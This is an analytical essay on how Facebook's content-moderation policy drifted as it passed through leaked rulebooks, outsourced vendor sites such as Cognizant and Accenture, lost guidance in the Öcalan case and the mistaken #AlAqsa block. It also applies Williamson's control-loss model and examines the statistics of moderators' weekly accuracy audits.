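Threats were harder to define. *Facebook's Content Screening Guidelines Leaked* (Morris, 2017) quotes the files' stated aim, which was to "disrupt potential real world harm." Facebook reasoned that people often use violent language to vent, and that a threat is not credible until its details suggest a plan. Moderators deleted "Someone shoot Trump" because heads of state had special protection, but they could leave up instructions for breaking a woman's neck. They also treated "I'm going to kill you" as an expression of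 dislike. If a man sent those words to a former wife he had beaten, she would have good reason to believe him, but a moderator who saw only the message and knew nothing of their history would be instructed not to treat it as a credible threat.

The white nationalism rule relied on what extremists called themselves. Slides leaked to Motherboard, which Facebook had added to its training materials in January 2018, banned praise and support for white supremacy but allowed both for white nationalism and white separatism. Facebook reasoned that nationalism did not always seem to be linked to racism, "at least not explicitly." It drew this distinction even though the same training materials acknowledged that the categories overlapped and that some white nationalists avoid the word "supremacy" because it sounds bad.

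Facebook used names as proxies on a much larger scale in a spreadsheet of banned groups and people. Moderators had to remove any post that praised, supported or represented anyone on it. Sana Jaffrey, who studied Indonesian politics at the University of Chicago, described such bans to The New York Times as a kind of shortcut, because moderators can spot a banned name or logo more easily than they can judge when a political view is dangerous.

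The shortcut failed in Indonesia, where Facebook told moderators to remove appeals for volcano victims because one of the co-sponsors was on the list. The ban was presumably meant to stop dangerous groups from gaining money and support, and few people would have considered disaster relief dangerous. But militant groups do use charity to win followers, and The New York Times doesn't report which group this was or who would have handled the money. If the co-sponsor was going to collect it, the rule may have worked as intended.

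Better rules could have fixed these failures only where the post contained the information moderators needed. The white nationalism rule was easy to repair, since Facebook could have banned white nationalism, white separatism and white supremacy alike, so that moderators didn't have to tell them apart. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an American civil rights group, argued that the first two are white supremacy, and that rewriting the materials would be neither difficult nor expensive. An exception for minors would have helped the teenager with the popular video. But no rule could have told a moderator that the man had beaten his wife or where the volcano money was going, so Facebook would have needed someone to find out.

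Facebook sometimes wrote exceptions to the list in time. In June 2018 it emailed moderators to allow praise of the Taliban if the post mentioned the group's decision to join a cease-fire. This fixed the rule for one event, but it added another instruction outside the main documents.

### Wrong text

Some rules failed because they were based on false information. On a slide about India, Facebook told moderators that any post degrading an entire religion broke Indian law and that they should flag it for removal. Chinmayi Arun, an Indian legal scholar, told The New York Times that this was wrong. Indian law prohibits blasphemy only under certain conditions, such as when the speaker intends to inflame violence.

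On another slide, Facebook told moderators that Indian law prohibits calls for an independent Kashmir, a claim some legal scholars dispute. It also told them to "look out for" the phrase "Free Kashmir," which is legal. Facebook said it was only asking for extra scrutiny, but it had also warned moderators that ignoring violations could get Facebook blocked in India. A moderator who had just read that warning would have had little reason to leave the slogan up.

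The New York Times' *5 Takeaways From Facebook’s Leaked Moderation Documents* blames the rule-writers, reporting that they were mostly young lawyers and engineers in California and that most had no experience in the regions they were making decisions about. Facebook disputed this and said that human rights experts, academics and former law enforcement officers also attended its policy meetings. Regardless of who attended, a lawyer who knew Indian law could have caught the error about religion in a few minutes.

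The correction would have been harder to write as a rule. If the law depends on whether the speaker means to inflame violence, an accurate slide would have to ask moderators to judge intent, and Facebook had adopted detailed rules largely to avoid questions like that. The slide's writer may have misunderstood the law, or may have understood it and left out intent because no moderator could judge it in ten seconds. If so, a more accurate slide would have made moderation somewhat less consistent, unless Facebook had moderators escalate every such post to someone who knew the law.

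### Stale text

Other guidelines were out of date. Facebook's file on the Balkans, last updated in 2016, described Ratko Mladic, the Bosnian Serb commander and war criminal, as a fugitive, although police had arrested him in 2011.

The error about Mladic probably changed few decisions. Extremists still celebrated him, and a moderator would presumably treat a post praising him the same way whether he was in hiding or in prison. The error matters more as a sign of how little attention the file got. Jasmin Mujanovic, an expert on the region, found that the guidelines barely covered the ultranationalist groups stoking violence at the time. A moderator who relied only on the file could follow every instruction in it and still miss a post supporting one of those groups.

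Facebook updated other documents often. Its trainers logged changes to the American hate speech slides that Motherboard obtained, adding new examples in November and December 2017 and again in February 2018. White supremacists had marched in Charlottesville in August 2017, and the company was under heavy pressure in the United States. The New York Times found a similar pattern in the list of banned groups. Facebook blocked dozens of far-right groups in Germany, where the authorities watched it closely, but only one in neighboring Austria. Two documents and a list are limited evidence, but they suggest that text went out of date mainly where nobody powerful was complaining.

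Facebook needed people who knew the region to review the Balkans file regularly, and a date after which moderators should stop trusting it. Better drafting would have helped little. A writer can leave out facts that are likely to change, such as whether a man is in prison, but no one in 2016 could have listed the groups that would matter in 2018.

### Text that contradicted a decision

In Myanmar the rulebook contradicted a decision Facebook had already made. Ma Ba Tha, an extremist Buddhist group, had used the site since 2014 to incite violence against Muslims. Facebook banned all positive mentions of the group in the spring of 2018. Nearly every employee whom The New York Times asked about the company's competence cited its response in Myanmar. But in its hate speech guidelines for the country, Facebook still told moderators not to remove posts supporting Ma Ba Tha. Activists said such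 posts remained widespread months after the ban. The Times reports that Facebook corrected the guidelines only after a Times reporter asked about them.

Facebook (2018) published a reply the next day denying that a paperwork error had let the group stay on the site. The company said it had designated Ma Ba Tha a hate organization in April, six months before the newspaper first contacted it, and had immediately begun removing posts that supported the group, both by searching for them and by responding to reports. It conceded that "there was one outdated training deck in circulation."

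The two accounts are mostly compatible. Facebook made the decision in April, and some moderators had instructions to do the opposite for months afterwards. The two sides disagree about how much those instructions mattered, which depends on how many moderators used the deck, and neither gives a number. The activists' reports suggest the effect was large, but posts could also have stayed up because nobody reported them or because too few moderators read Burmese.

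This fits the definition of policy drift better than the napalm photograph does. Nobody disputes what the people in charge intended, because they had announced it inside the company. From the day of the ban, the instructions differed from that intention, though nobody had decided that they should. The difference also pushed decisions in one direction, since every moderator who followed the deck would leave up the same posts.

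The rule failed because Facebook had written it in more than one place. The instruction itself was clear, so better wording would not have helped. If the guidelines on Myanmar had told moderators to check the list of banned groups, one change to the list would have been enough. With dozens of presentations and no master file, someone had to remember every document that mentioned Ma Ba Tha and correct each one.

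### Facebook's replies

Facebook confirmed that the documents in The New York Times were authentic but said it had updated some of them since the leak. This is a fair point about leaked files in general but a weaker defense against the charge that text was out of date, because Facebook had not updated the Balkans file for two years when the reporter saw it.

The company also said that the files were only for training. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that they "aren't meant to serve as a proxy for Facebook policy" and that they gave reviewers specifics, including unusual cases (*Facebook’s Reported ‘Rulebooks’ Show It’s Got a Serious Content Moderation Problem*, 2018). Moderators told The New York Times that they used the files for reference every day. Even if Facebook was right, a new moderator in Myanmar would still have learned from the training deck to leave up support for Ma Ba Tha, and would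 not have looked elsewhere without a reason to doubt it.

Facebook responded to the accusation of secrecy by saying that it had published its guidelines, announced changes every month, and would soon add a public log of those changes. These disclosures were a real improvement, but they covered only the Community Standards. Nobody outside the company could have used them to discover that an internal presentation on Myanmar was wrong, or to see which groups were on its banned list.

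Facebook's representatives most often argued in the company's defense that errors are unavoidable. "Even if you're 99 percent accurate, you're going to have a lot of mistakes," Bickert told The New York Times. The arithmetic is right, but it accounts only for individual slips, and the rulebooks' failures were in the rules themselves. A moderator who applied the Indian slide with perfect accuracy would have flagged lawful criticism of religion every time. Facebook's size can explain such failures only indirectly, because a company working in more than 50 languages has many slides to keep correct.

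In Motherboard's *How Facebook Trains Content Moderators*, an interview from June 2018, Facebook spokeswoman Carolyn Glanville said that when many reviewers make mistakes on the same kind of content, the company considers whether the policy has a gap. This is a sensible way to find rules that moderators misunderstand or can't apply, but it would not have found the error about Indian law, because a moderator who followed the slide would not have appeared to be making a mistake.

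## How the rules changed at the Cognizant and Accenture sites

Even a sound guideline could lead to decisions Facebook did not want, because moderators learned what it meant from several sources that sometimes conflicted. At Cognizant's site in Phoenix, Newton counted four "sources of truth": Facebook's guidelines, a commentary on them called Known Questions, talk among moderators, and posts on an internal feed.

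The rule on violent videos passed through all four. The Community Standards prohibited videos of murder, so when a trainee whom Newton calls Chloe had to judge a video of a fatal stabbing in front of her class, she knew that moderators had to remove it. But other violent images could stay if moderators marked them as disturbing, so moderators needed to know which images to remove and which to mark.

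Moderators could consult Known Questions, which ran to 15,000 words, about as long as the first rulebook Dave Willner drafted for the whole site. Until 2018, it was a separate document that they had to check against the guidelines every day. Facebook then merged it into the guidelines to make searching easier.

Moderators also asked one another for guidance. After a mass shooting, they would try to agree on whether a particular image was bad enough to delete. Sometimes they agreed on the wrong answer, and managers had to walk the floor to correct them.

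Some of the colleagues whose opinions counted had also come to believe the posts they were judging. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Chloe heard moderators repeat a conspiracy theory that a surviving student was too old to be in school. A moderator can believe a hoax and still delete it, and Newton doesn't report that such beliefs changed any decisions, but they can't have made the moderators' consensus more reliable.

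Official policy changes usually arrived every other Wednesday, but smaller instructions about developing events came almost daily, often through Workplace, a version of Facebook for use inside companies. The Workplace feed caused the most trouble because it ranked posts by engagement, which could put an old instruction above the one that replaced it. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because of an outdated post at the top of their feed.

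A former moderator, Diana, said that during events such as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers would post an instruction to delete a video and, within hours, post another to keep it. Two moderators who had seen different posts could therefore make opposite decisions about the same video, and an auditor who had read only the later post would mark the deletion as an error even though it followed a manager's instruction. Diana complained that the confusion was hurting moderators' accuracy scores.

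These mistakes were probably closer to random error than to policy drift. Older posts have had more time to attract comments, so the ranking may have put managers' first instructions above later ones. But the first instruction might be to remove a video after one shooting and to leave one up after another, so the errors would partly cancel out. Managers could also have easily prevented them by editing the original post instead of writing a new one.

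Facebook also sent Phoenix slide decks on special topics, often before grim anniversaries. Moderators said these contained embarrassing errors. In its messages over one year, Facebook called some members of the House of Representatives senators, gave the wrong date for an election and got the name of the Parkland school wrong. Most of these errors would not have changed a decision, though the wrong date could have misled a moderator checking a post about when to vote.

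### Rules that began at the sites

Managers at the sites also made their own rules. The Community Standards did not explicitly prohibit images of people choking each other during sex, so moderators in Phoenix had no clear instruction about them. Three former moderators told Newton that a team leader decided to allow such images unless the fingers pressed into the skin of the person's neck.

Like Facebook's policy team, the team leader replaced a hard question with a check for a visible feature, presumably to separate posed pictures from dangerous ones. The test might work tolerably well for hands, but it covers only fingers, so a moderator who took it literally would allow a picture of someone choking another person with a belt. Facebook's policy team could also make this kind of mistake, but its rule would at least have applied everywhere. The Phoenix test applied at one site, or perhaps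 to one team, so moderators elsewhere could have reached the opposite decision on the same picture.

Facebook does not seem to have told the moderators what it wanted, so it is hard to say whether the choking test led them away from its intent. The test might even have matched what the policy team would have chosen. But the decision belonged to the policy team, and there is no sign that anyone in Phoenix consulted them.

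A second local rule had a much clearer effect. A moderator told The New York Times about an officewide rule to approve any post that nobody present could read. The rule saves the time it would take to find someone who knows the language, but its errors all leave threats and hate speech up, most often in the languages with the fewest moderators. The newspaper suggests that the practice may have helped to fuel violence in Myanmar and Sri Lanka, where moderators routinely left up posts that encouraged ethnic cleansing.

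If the account is accurate, this rule is a better example of policy drift than the choking test, because Facebook had told vendors what to do. Facebook said that approving unread posts would violate its rules, which included procedures for unfamiliar languages. But the account depends on one anonymous moderator, and the newspaper doesn't name the site or the vendor.

Justin Osofsky, the Facebook vice president in charge of these contracts, said any such corner-cutting probably came from midlevel managers at the vendors, acting on their own. He may well be right, and his account fits what the Phoenix moderators said about the choking test. But his use of "probably" suggests that Facebook didn't know. The New York Times reports that the vendors largely policed themselves and that Facebook had limited power over them because it needed them for its own expansion.

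Even a manager acting alone was responding to pressure. Moderators told the newspaper that they felt pressed to review about a thousand posts a day, at eight to ten seconds each, though Facebook said it gave them ample time and set no quotas. A manager with a long queue and nobody who reads Sinhala has an obvious reason to approve the Sinhala posts.

A dispute about breaks is another reason to be careful about blaming the vendors. Dwoskin reports in *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle* (2019) that Facebook allowed moderators unlimited "wellness time" to recover from what they had seen. Accenture also said the time was unlimited, but its moderators in Austin, Texas, had a document from its managers that limited it to 45 minutes a week, or nine minutes a day. Newton found that Cognizant's moderators in Phoenix also got nine minutes a day. Two competing companies are unlikely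 to have chosen that number independently, so the limit may have come from Facebook's contracts or from someone at Facebook rather than from the vendors.

### Accenture's part

Facebook's closest tie was to Accenture, a consulting firm better known for advising large companies and governments. The Irish Times' *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, a reprint of a 2021 New York Times investigation, traces the relationship to a 2007 settlement with New York's attorney general, in which Facebook agreed to take down pornographic posts within 24 hours of a user's report. Facebook's own staff could not keep up. Outsourcing was cheaper than hiring, brought tax advantages, and let Facebook add or cut moderators quickly in places where it had no office.

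Accenture began doing accounting work for Facebook in 2010 and moderation in 2012. That year Facebook sent its own employees to Manila and Warsaw to teach Accenture's workers how to use Facebook's software and when to leave a post up, take it down or escalate it. There were only a few dozen moderators, so a trainee with a question about a rule could ask someone from the company that had written it.

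Accenture grew from about 300 workers in 2015 to about 3,000 in 2016, so at least about nine in ten moderators were new. Newcomers usually learn the unwritten parts of a job from experienced colleagues, and Accenture had very few of them. By 2021 it employed more than a third of the 15,000 people who moderated for Facebook. At least nine other consulting and staffing firms had also done this work since 2012, some through subcontractors.

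Accenture's contracts with Facebook, which covered moderation and other services, were worth at least $500 million a year. The Irish Times doesn't say how much of that went to moderation. The size of the contracts helps explain why executives who ran the account told Accenture's chief executive that Facebook was too lucrative a client to lose.

Fifteen current and former employees said that Facebook set demanding hiring targets and performance goals and changed its policies so often that Accenture struggled to keep up. Joshua Sklar, who moderated for Accenture in Austin until April 2021, told The New Republic, "They were always changing up the guidance." He had to be ready to justify any decision by citing the policy, which is difficult when the policy keeps changing.

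Meta, Facebook's parent company, says it spends two weeks preparing moderators for a policy change, with short videos on minor updates and classes on larger ones, before it starts enforcing it. If changes still came every other Wednesday, as they had in Phoenix, moderators would have finished learning about one batch just as the next arrived. Managers also could hardly have spent two weeks preparing moderators before posting an instruction about a shooting that had happened that morning.

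In Austin it was also hard to tell which instructions came from Facebook and which came from Accenture. Dwoskin found moderators working on an Accenture floor inside a Facebook office. They logged into two systems, one built by each company, and had an email account with each. In February 2019 Accenture's managers told them to keep their phones away from their desks and to spend their breaks inside the building. After moderators protested, a Facebook executive called this a "misunderstanding" of both companies' policies and said there were no new rules. The moderators later asked to receive all new policies in writing.

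### Sending a question back up

Moderators could have caught many of these problems by asking Facebook what it meant. Before vendors took over most of the work, a doubtful case went through few steps, and a supervisor who left in 2012 remembered just sending it up the chain. In Phoenix, moderators' questions had to get past the vendor before they reached Facebook.

Cognizant moderators who raised a hand for a subject matter expert lost time waiting. Cognizant set no official quota, but managers asked moderators to explain themselves if their daily total fell into the 200s. If the expert didn't know the answer either, someone could escalate the question to Facebook. But every moderator Newton asked said Cognizant's managers discouraged this, apparently because they feared that too many questions would annoy Facebook.

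The Cognizant managers' reluctance to ask Facebook questions was understandable, because a client that receives a stream of questions may conclude that the vendor has trained its staff badly. But moderators still had to decide on the difficult posts. Newton links the managers' reluctance directly to the choking test, which the team leader made up because Facebook's text didn't cover the case. Facebook could have settled the matter for every site with a single sentence if Cognizant had asked.

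Sklar described a similar barrier at Accenture. In the investigation that The Irish Times reprinted, he said workers risked a reprimand if they bypassed their managers and wrote to Facebook about content problems. He said this made Facebook slower to notice and respond to such problems. Facebook replied that anyone reviewing content could escalate concerns.

Both statements may be true. Facebook may have meant that every moderator could pass a concern to a manager, who could pass it on. Sklar was talking about what happened to people who skipped that manager. A team leader who thinks a question isn't worth the client's time can stop it from going further. The Irish Times doesn't report how many questions moderators raised, how many reached Facebook, or how many led it to change a guideline, so we can't tell from its reporting how often this happened.

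There is also evidence that moderators could reach Facebook when they had another channel. The Austin moderators worked in a Facebook office and could use all of Workplace. Thousands of people saw or commented on their complaints, and some of Facebook's own employees posted letters on their behalf, which is how the order about phones reached an executive. But these complaints were about pay and breaks, not the content rules. Only about 3,000 of the 15,000 moderators worked in Facebook's offices, and the rest had more limited access to Workplace.

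Sklar wanted to go further and let moderators help write the policy. He argued that Facebook would never have an effective policy otherwise. Brian Fishman, a counterterrorism expert at Facebook, told The New York Times that the company should consider leaving more decisions to moderators, who might understand local culture better. Facebook had adopted detailed rules to make moderation consistent. It would have lost some of that consistency under Fishman's proposal but not under Sklar's, because moderators can help write a rule and then all apply it the same way.

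### An exception that Facebook lost

Facebook itself, not a vendor, lost track of one of its policies. It classed the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that wants a Kurdish state, and Abdullah Öcalan, one of its founders, as dangerous, so moderators had to remove posts that supported either. Turkey has held Öcalan on the prison island of Imrali since 1999. In 2017, partly because of international concern about his treatment, Facebook wrote guidance that allowed users to discuss the prison conditions of people it had classed as dangerous.

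A year later, Facebook moved to a new review system and accidentally left the guidance out. The Oversight Board, the independent body that hears appeals against Facebook's decisions, said in its 2021 ruling *Öcalan's isolation* that the company had also not shared the guidance across its policy team. The text remained in an annex to some training materials, where moderators could in theory have found it.

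In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and urged people to talk about ending his isolation, through protests, reading groups, memes and other means. The post did not mention the PKK or call for his release. Facebook's software flagged it, a moderator removed it, and a second moderator upheld the removal. The user appealed to the Board. Facebook found the 2017 guidance only while preparing to explain the decision, and restored the post in April.

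This is one of the best-documented examples of policy drift at Facebook. The company had decided to allow such posts and never reversed that decision, but the loss of the guidance pushed every affected decision towards removal. Facebook admitted the mistake, so the case doesn't depend on the memories of unhappy workers. The size of the effect is unknown, because Facebook told the Board it could not work out how many posts moderators had removed while the guidance was missing, and it didn't track error rates for individual rules within its policy on dangerous people and groups.

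The missing guidance may not have been the only cause. The Board thought moderators should have left the post up even without it, because a call to discuss a man's prison conditions isn't support for his organization. If so, both moderators read "support" too broadly. The guidance would still have helped, since it was written to prevent that reading.

The loss lasted three years partly because Facebook had never told users about the exception. The Board pointed out that people can report a company's mistakes only if they know its rules. Moderators had never heard of the exception either, so they could hardly ask about it.

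Meta promised to restore the guidance, train moderators on it and look for other missing policies. But it rejected the Board's advice to check whether the mistake had affected its automated systems. Meta explained that moderators answer guiding questions about each post, and their answers help train those systems. The lost guidance was part of the extra material that helps moderators answer the questions, not one of the questions themselves, so Meta concluded that its absence could not have affected the systems.

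Meta's argument doesn't rule out an effect on the software. Suppose one of the questions asks whether a post supports a dangerous person. A moderator who has read the guidance answers no for the post about Öcalan, and one who hasn't read it answers yes. If the software learns from the answers, it learns something different in each case. The effect may have been tiny, because few posts discuss the prison conditions of terrorists.

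### How a mosque got onto a block list

In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, a worker at one of Meta's outside providers mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, which hid it from search results. BSR, a consultancy that Meta hired to review its conduct in that period, reported in 2022 that the worker was using an updated list from the US Treasury, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. But people were using the hashtag extensively to write about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest places in Islam, which Israeli police had entered on May 7.

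The worker was trying to carry out a real policy, and most of the steps were reasonable. The Treasury had listed a group, Facebook wanted to keep such groups off its platforms, and someone had to choose which words to block. But the worker chose a word that the group takes from the name of a mosque. Facebook's policy team sometimes wrote similarly bad proxies, but here someone outside the company could put one into effect without approval. The mistake affected everyone who searched for the hashtag, rather than a single post as a moderator's wrong decision would.

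According to BSR's timeline, the problem with #AlAqsa was reported on May 11 and Meta published the reason on May 12, though BSR doesn't say how long the block had been in place. Facebook took three years to discover that it had lost the guidance on prisoners. The hashtag problem was probably found sooner because anyone who searched for #AlAqsa could see that something was wrong, while a user whose post about Öcalan disappeared had no way of knowing that an exception existed.

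BSR blamed a lack of oversight at Meta and recommended that Meta's own employees approve any keyword that outsourced staff wanted to block. Meta (2022) replied that it had made the change, and that vendors now propose keywords while internal expert teams decide whether to block them. This extra check should help, provided the approver knows the keyword's other meanings.

BSR also thought that Meta's software for detecting violations was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because it had been trained on decisions by reviewers who lacked the necessary language skills and cultural knowledge. Moderators' mistakes can therefore affect later decisions, a possibility Meta had dismissed in the Öcalan case.

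### Williamson's model of control loss

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson proposed a simple model of how leaders lose control of an organization as their instructions pass down through it. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his argument at length. Williamson started from experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story or a picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognizable cat. People in such chains often believed they had passed on everything important.

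Williamson defined control, written *a*, as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. It lies between 0 and 1. An organization with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handovers between them. If *a* is the same at each handover, the share of the original intent that reaches the bottom is

*A* = *a*^(*n* − 1)

Suppose a policy passes from Facebook's policy team to a vendor's managers, then to trainers, team leaders and moderators, for a total of four handovers. If each handover preserves 95 percent of the intent, the moderators carry out 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, of it. If each preserves 90 percent, they carry out about 66 percent.

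Williamson wanted to explain why firms don't grow forever. If every manager supervises ten people, a firm with five levels has 10,000 workers at the bottom, but with *a* at 0.95 they do only as much useful work as about 8,100 perfectly directed ones. Each new level adds workers but makes all of them less effective, and eventually another level costs more than it earns.

Williamson thought control loss would occur even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' goals, and that it would be worse if they didn't. So some of Facebook's intent could have failed to reach Phoenix even if every midlevel manager had been diligent and honest.

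Williamson's model doesn't explain why a particular handover loses as much as it does. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, points out that Williamson took *a* as given and left conflicting interests out of the mathematics. Those interests seem to have mattered a great deal at Cognizant, where managers who feared annoying a client had a reason not to ask what a rule meant. The handover from Facebook to a vendor may therefore have lost more than the handover from a trainer to a class.

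Multiplying the shares also assumes that each handover loses a new part of what remains. But the same subtle exception might be the most likely to go missing at every stage. If all four handovers would lose the same 5 percent, 95 percent gets through instead of 81 percent. Bartlett's subjects also saw only the previous person's version, whereas Facebook's moderators could read the internal guidelines themselves. The model therefore best fits what Facebook did not write down, such as the reason for a rule.

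Above all, Williamson left out corrections from below, assuming that once a level has garbled part of an instruction, nobody further down restores it. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected in 1980 that effective monitoring could reduce the errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful to the original than the original is.

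Their reply works for Bartlett's owl but not for Facebook. The eighteenth person in the chain could not have known that the first drawing was an owl, but a moderator who reads Arabic knows that Al-Aqsa is a mosque, whatever the block list implies. Moderators who doubt an instruction can also ask the people who wrote it, if their managers let them. In the example with four handovers, about 19 percent of the intent is lost. If moderators noticed half of that loss and Facebook corrected it, about 91 percent of the intent would remain, instead of 81 percent.

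In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's model, a manager needs information from a subordinate to give good orders, and noise affects the messages in both directions. They simulated ten organizations over 100 rounds of decisions, and in eight of them control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. The other two also failed when the simulation ran for longer. Control collapsed only when they assumed that a poor request for information damages the answer more than proportionately. With a simpler assumption, nothing collapsed, and they say that the model proves nothing. But the mechanism is plausible, because a policy team that rarely hears how its last rule went wrong will know less when it writes the next one.

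Organizations can build in ways to recover lost control. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* (Evans, 1984) used Williamson's model to simulate several, including mentoring and dual hierarchies, in which people answer to more than one line of managers. The Austin moderators had something like a second line when they could write to Facebook's staff on Workplace. Meta's new check on blocked keywords should also reduce control loss, even though it adds people to the chain, which can only increase the loss in Williamson's model. Those people are there to catch mistakes, not just to pass on a message.

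In the cases that became public, outsiders prompted most of the corrections. Facebook fixed its guidelines on Myanmar after a reporter's question, an Instagram user's appeal led to the discovery of the lost guidance on prisoners, and Meta looked into the #AlAqsa block after someone reported it. Moderators may have got other mistakes fixed quietly, with much less attention. But they had applied the incomplete policy on prisoners for three years, and none of them seems to have told anyone who could restore the missing page.

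## What the accuracy score measured

Vendors audited their moderators' decisions every week, but moderators still applied an incomplete policy on prisoners for three years. An audit could catch that mistake only if the auditor already knew about the missing guidance. The audits were generally better at finding moderators who departed from the usual reading of a rule than rules that everyone misread.

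### How the audit worked

Each week, a QA in Phoenix rechecked 50 or 60 of a moderator's decisions, only about 3 to 4 percent of the total. The moderator could appeal each error the QA marked, and Facebook's own employees then reviewed some of the QA's judgments.

Newton describes the score in one passage as the share of audited decisions that Facebook's own employees agreed with, and in another as coming from both the QAs' and Facebook's reviews. The difference matters because a QA in Phoenix had probably picked up the same local interpretations of the rules as the moderators, while a Facebook employee might have known what the policy team meant. Newton doesn't say how many of the QAs' decisions Facebook rechecked.

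Moderators picked the reason for a removal from what Barrett calls a long drop-down menu, and a correct removal with the wrong reason lowered their accuracy score as much as a wrong decision. Facebook had some grounds for this, since it publishes its removals by type of violation and wrong reasons would distort those figures. But a moderator who removed a beheading video and selected the wrong reason lost the same point as one who left the video up.

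### Targets and results

Facebook set Phoenix an accuracy target of 95 percent, but Cognizant never held that level for long. Its score usually ranged from the high 80s to the low 90s and was about 92 when Newton published his article in February 2019.

Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, also scored 92 percent, against a target of 98. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, summarizing a later investigation by Newton, reports that this score made it Facebook's worst-performing site in North America. Phoenix had scored about the same a few months earlier, so either Phoenix had since improved or the two sites were nearly tied for last.

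Barrett says Facebook's general goal for its sites was 98 percent. Christopher Gray and Sean Burke, who moderated for CPL in Dublin, told him they lost their jobs because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s. Those scores would have been close to the target in Phoenix. Accenture's workers told The Irish Times that the company could fire them if they made mistakes more than 5 percent of the time. None of these accounts explains why the targets differed.

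### How much of a weekly score was luck

With only 50 or 60 decisions in the sample, a moderator's score could change a good deal from week to week by chance. The following calculation is an illustration, not a record of anyone's scores. It assumes 55 independent samples, a target of 95 percent, and an auditor who is always right. Two errors then give a score of 96.4, which passes, and three give 94.5, which fails. If *e* is the moderator's true error rate, the chance of failing in a given week is

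1 − [(1 − *e*)^55 + 55*e*(1 − *e*)^54 + 1,485*e*²(1 − *e*)^53]

| Share of decisions the moderator gets right | Weeks with a score below 95 |
|---|---|
| 98 percent | about 10 percent |
| 95 percent | about 52 percent |
| 92 percent | about 83 percent |
| 90 percent | about 92 percent |

The 52 percent looks worse than it is, because someone whose true accuracy is exactly at the threshold will score below it about half the time under almost any test. It is more troubling that a moderator who gets 98 percent of decisions right would still score below 95 in about five weeks of a year. Small changes in sample size also matter. With 60 decisions, three errors make exactly 95 percent, and the same moderator would fall short in only about 3 percent of weeks.

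Cognizant could have reduced this noise by judging moderators on several weeks of samples at once. Over four weeks, or 220 samples, the 98 percent moderator would score below 95 percent less than once in 500 times. Newton reports that Cognizant offered coaching and a remedial program before it fired anyone, so one bad week was probably not enough to get someone fired. But three former moderators told him the program was often a pretext for getting rid of people.

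Decisions were also less independent than the calculation assumes. A moderator who misunderstood a rule about one video might misjudge twenty copies of it in the same week, which would make the score vary more.

Sampling error hardly affected the score for a whole site. If 1,000 moderators each had 55 decisions audited, the site's score would be based on 55,000 decisions, and its margin of error would be about a quarter of a percentage point. Facebook could therefore be confident that moderators at a site scoring 92 agreed with auditors less often than those at a site scoring 95.

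### Agreement, the written rule and the purpose

That confidence applies only to agreement between moderators and auditors. A score of 92 might mean that 92 percent of moderators' decisions matched their auditors' decisions, followed Facebook's written rules, or did what the policy was meant to do. A Phoenix moderator whom Newton calls Miguel said the number was "fake" because he thought it measured only agreement. If he and the auditor both allowed "the obvious sale of heroin," he said, Cognizant would count the decision as correct.

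Miguel's example and two others show how the three measures can come apart:

| Decision | Agreement | Written rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator and QA both allow an obvious heroin sale | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Moderator and QA both allow "Autistic people should be sterilized" | Correct | Correct, as the site read it | Wrong |
| Moderator deletes a photograph of an apparently dead baby, and the QA would keep it | Wrong | Disputed | Probably correct |

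In Dublin, Gray reviewed a photograph of a baby with closed eyes and limp arms, and an adult's foot pressing on its chest. Gray took it for a violent death and deleted it. The QA argued at length that there wasn't enough evidence that the baby was dead and counted the deletion as an error, and the picture went back up. The QA may have read the rule correctly, but it is hard to believe that anyone on the policy team wanted that picture on the site.

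Miguel's example is less damaging than it sounds. If a moderator and a QA each make a careless mistake on one post in twenty, independently, they will both be wrong about the same post only once in 400, and Facebook's own employees also had a chance to catch it. The audit was quite good at finding carelessness but weakest at detecting policy drift, because a moderator and a QA who share a misreading agree every time.

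The score could also be too low, because an auditor's mistakes can count against the moderator. Suppose that moderators and auditors each get 95 percent of simple keep-or-remove decisions right, with independent errors. They will agree on only 90.5 percent of posts. On the same assumptions, a score of 92 would mean that each was right about 96 percent of the time, and reaching Tampa's target of 98 would require each to be right 99 percent of the time. Auditors' mistakes may therefore explain some of Cognizant's apparent failure.

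Facebook conceded that accuracy was hard to define. In 2018 it set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts chaired by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale, to assess its published figures on moderation. Facebook paid the members (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2019). The group urged Facebook to publish accuracy rates. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) replied that reasonable people might disagree about whether some posts broke the rules, so it was difficult to say whether a moderator had labeled them "accurately." Publishing one rate for the whole platform is a different task from managing staff, but QAs in Phoenix and Dublin were marking these same ambiguous posts right or wrong, and a moderator could lose their job over a few posts marked wrong.

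The experts also suggested comparing moderators' decisions with users' understanding of the Community Standards, not only with an internal "correct" interpretation. Facebook declined, saying that users often did not know or understand the standards and that it could act on very few of their reports. This is a reasonable objection to letting users judge accuracy, since they are no better placed than a QA to know what the policy team meant. But the comparison might have helped identify rules to review, because users had not learned the policy at a vendor's site.

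### What moderators gained by following the auditor

Newton writes that, in the short term, an error was whatever a QA said it was. Moderators so had good reason to appeal every error, which they called "getting the point back." Clifford Jeudy, who moderated in Tampa, told Barrett that by his estimate QAs had reversed about two-thirds of his errors. Reversals on that scale could decide whether a moderator passed. A moderator with six errors in 55 decisions scores 89 percent, and getting four of them reversed raises the score to 96 percent.

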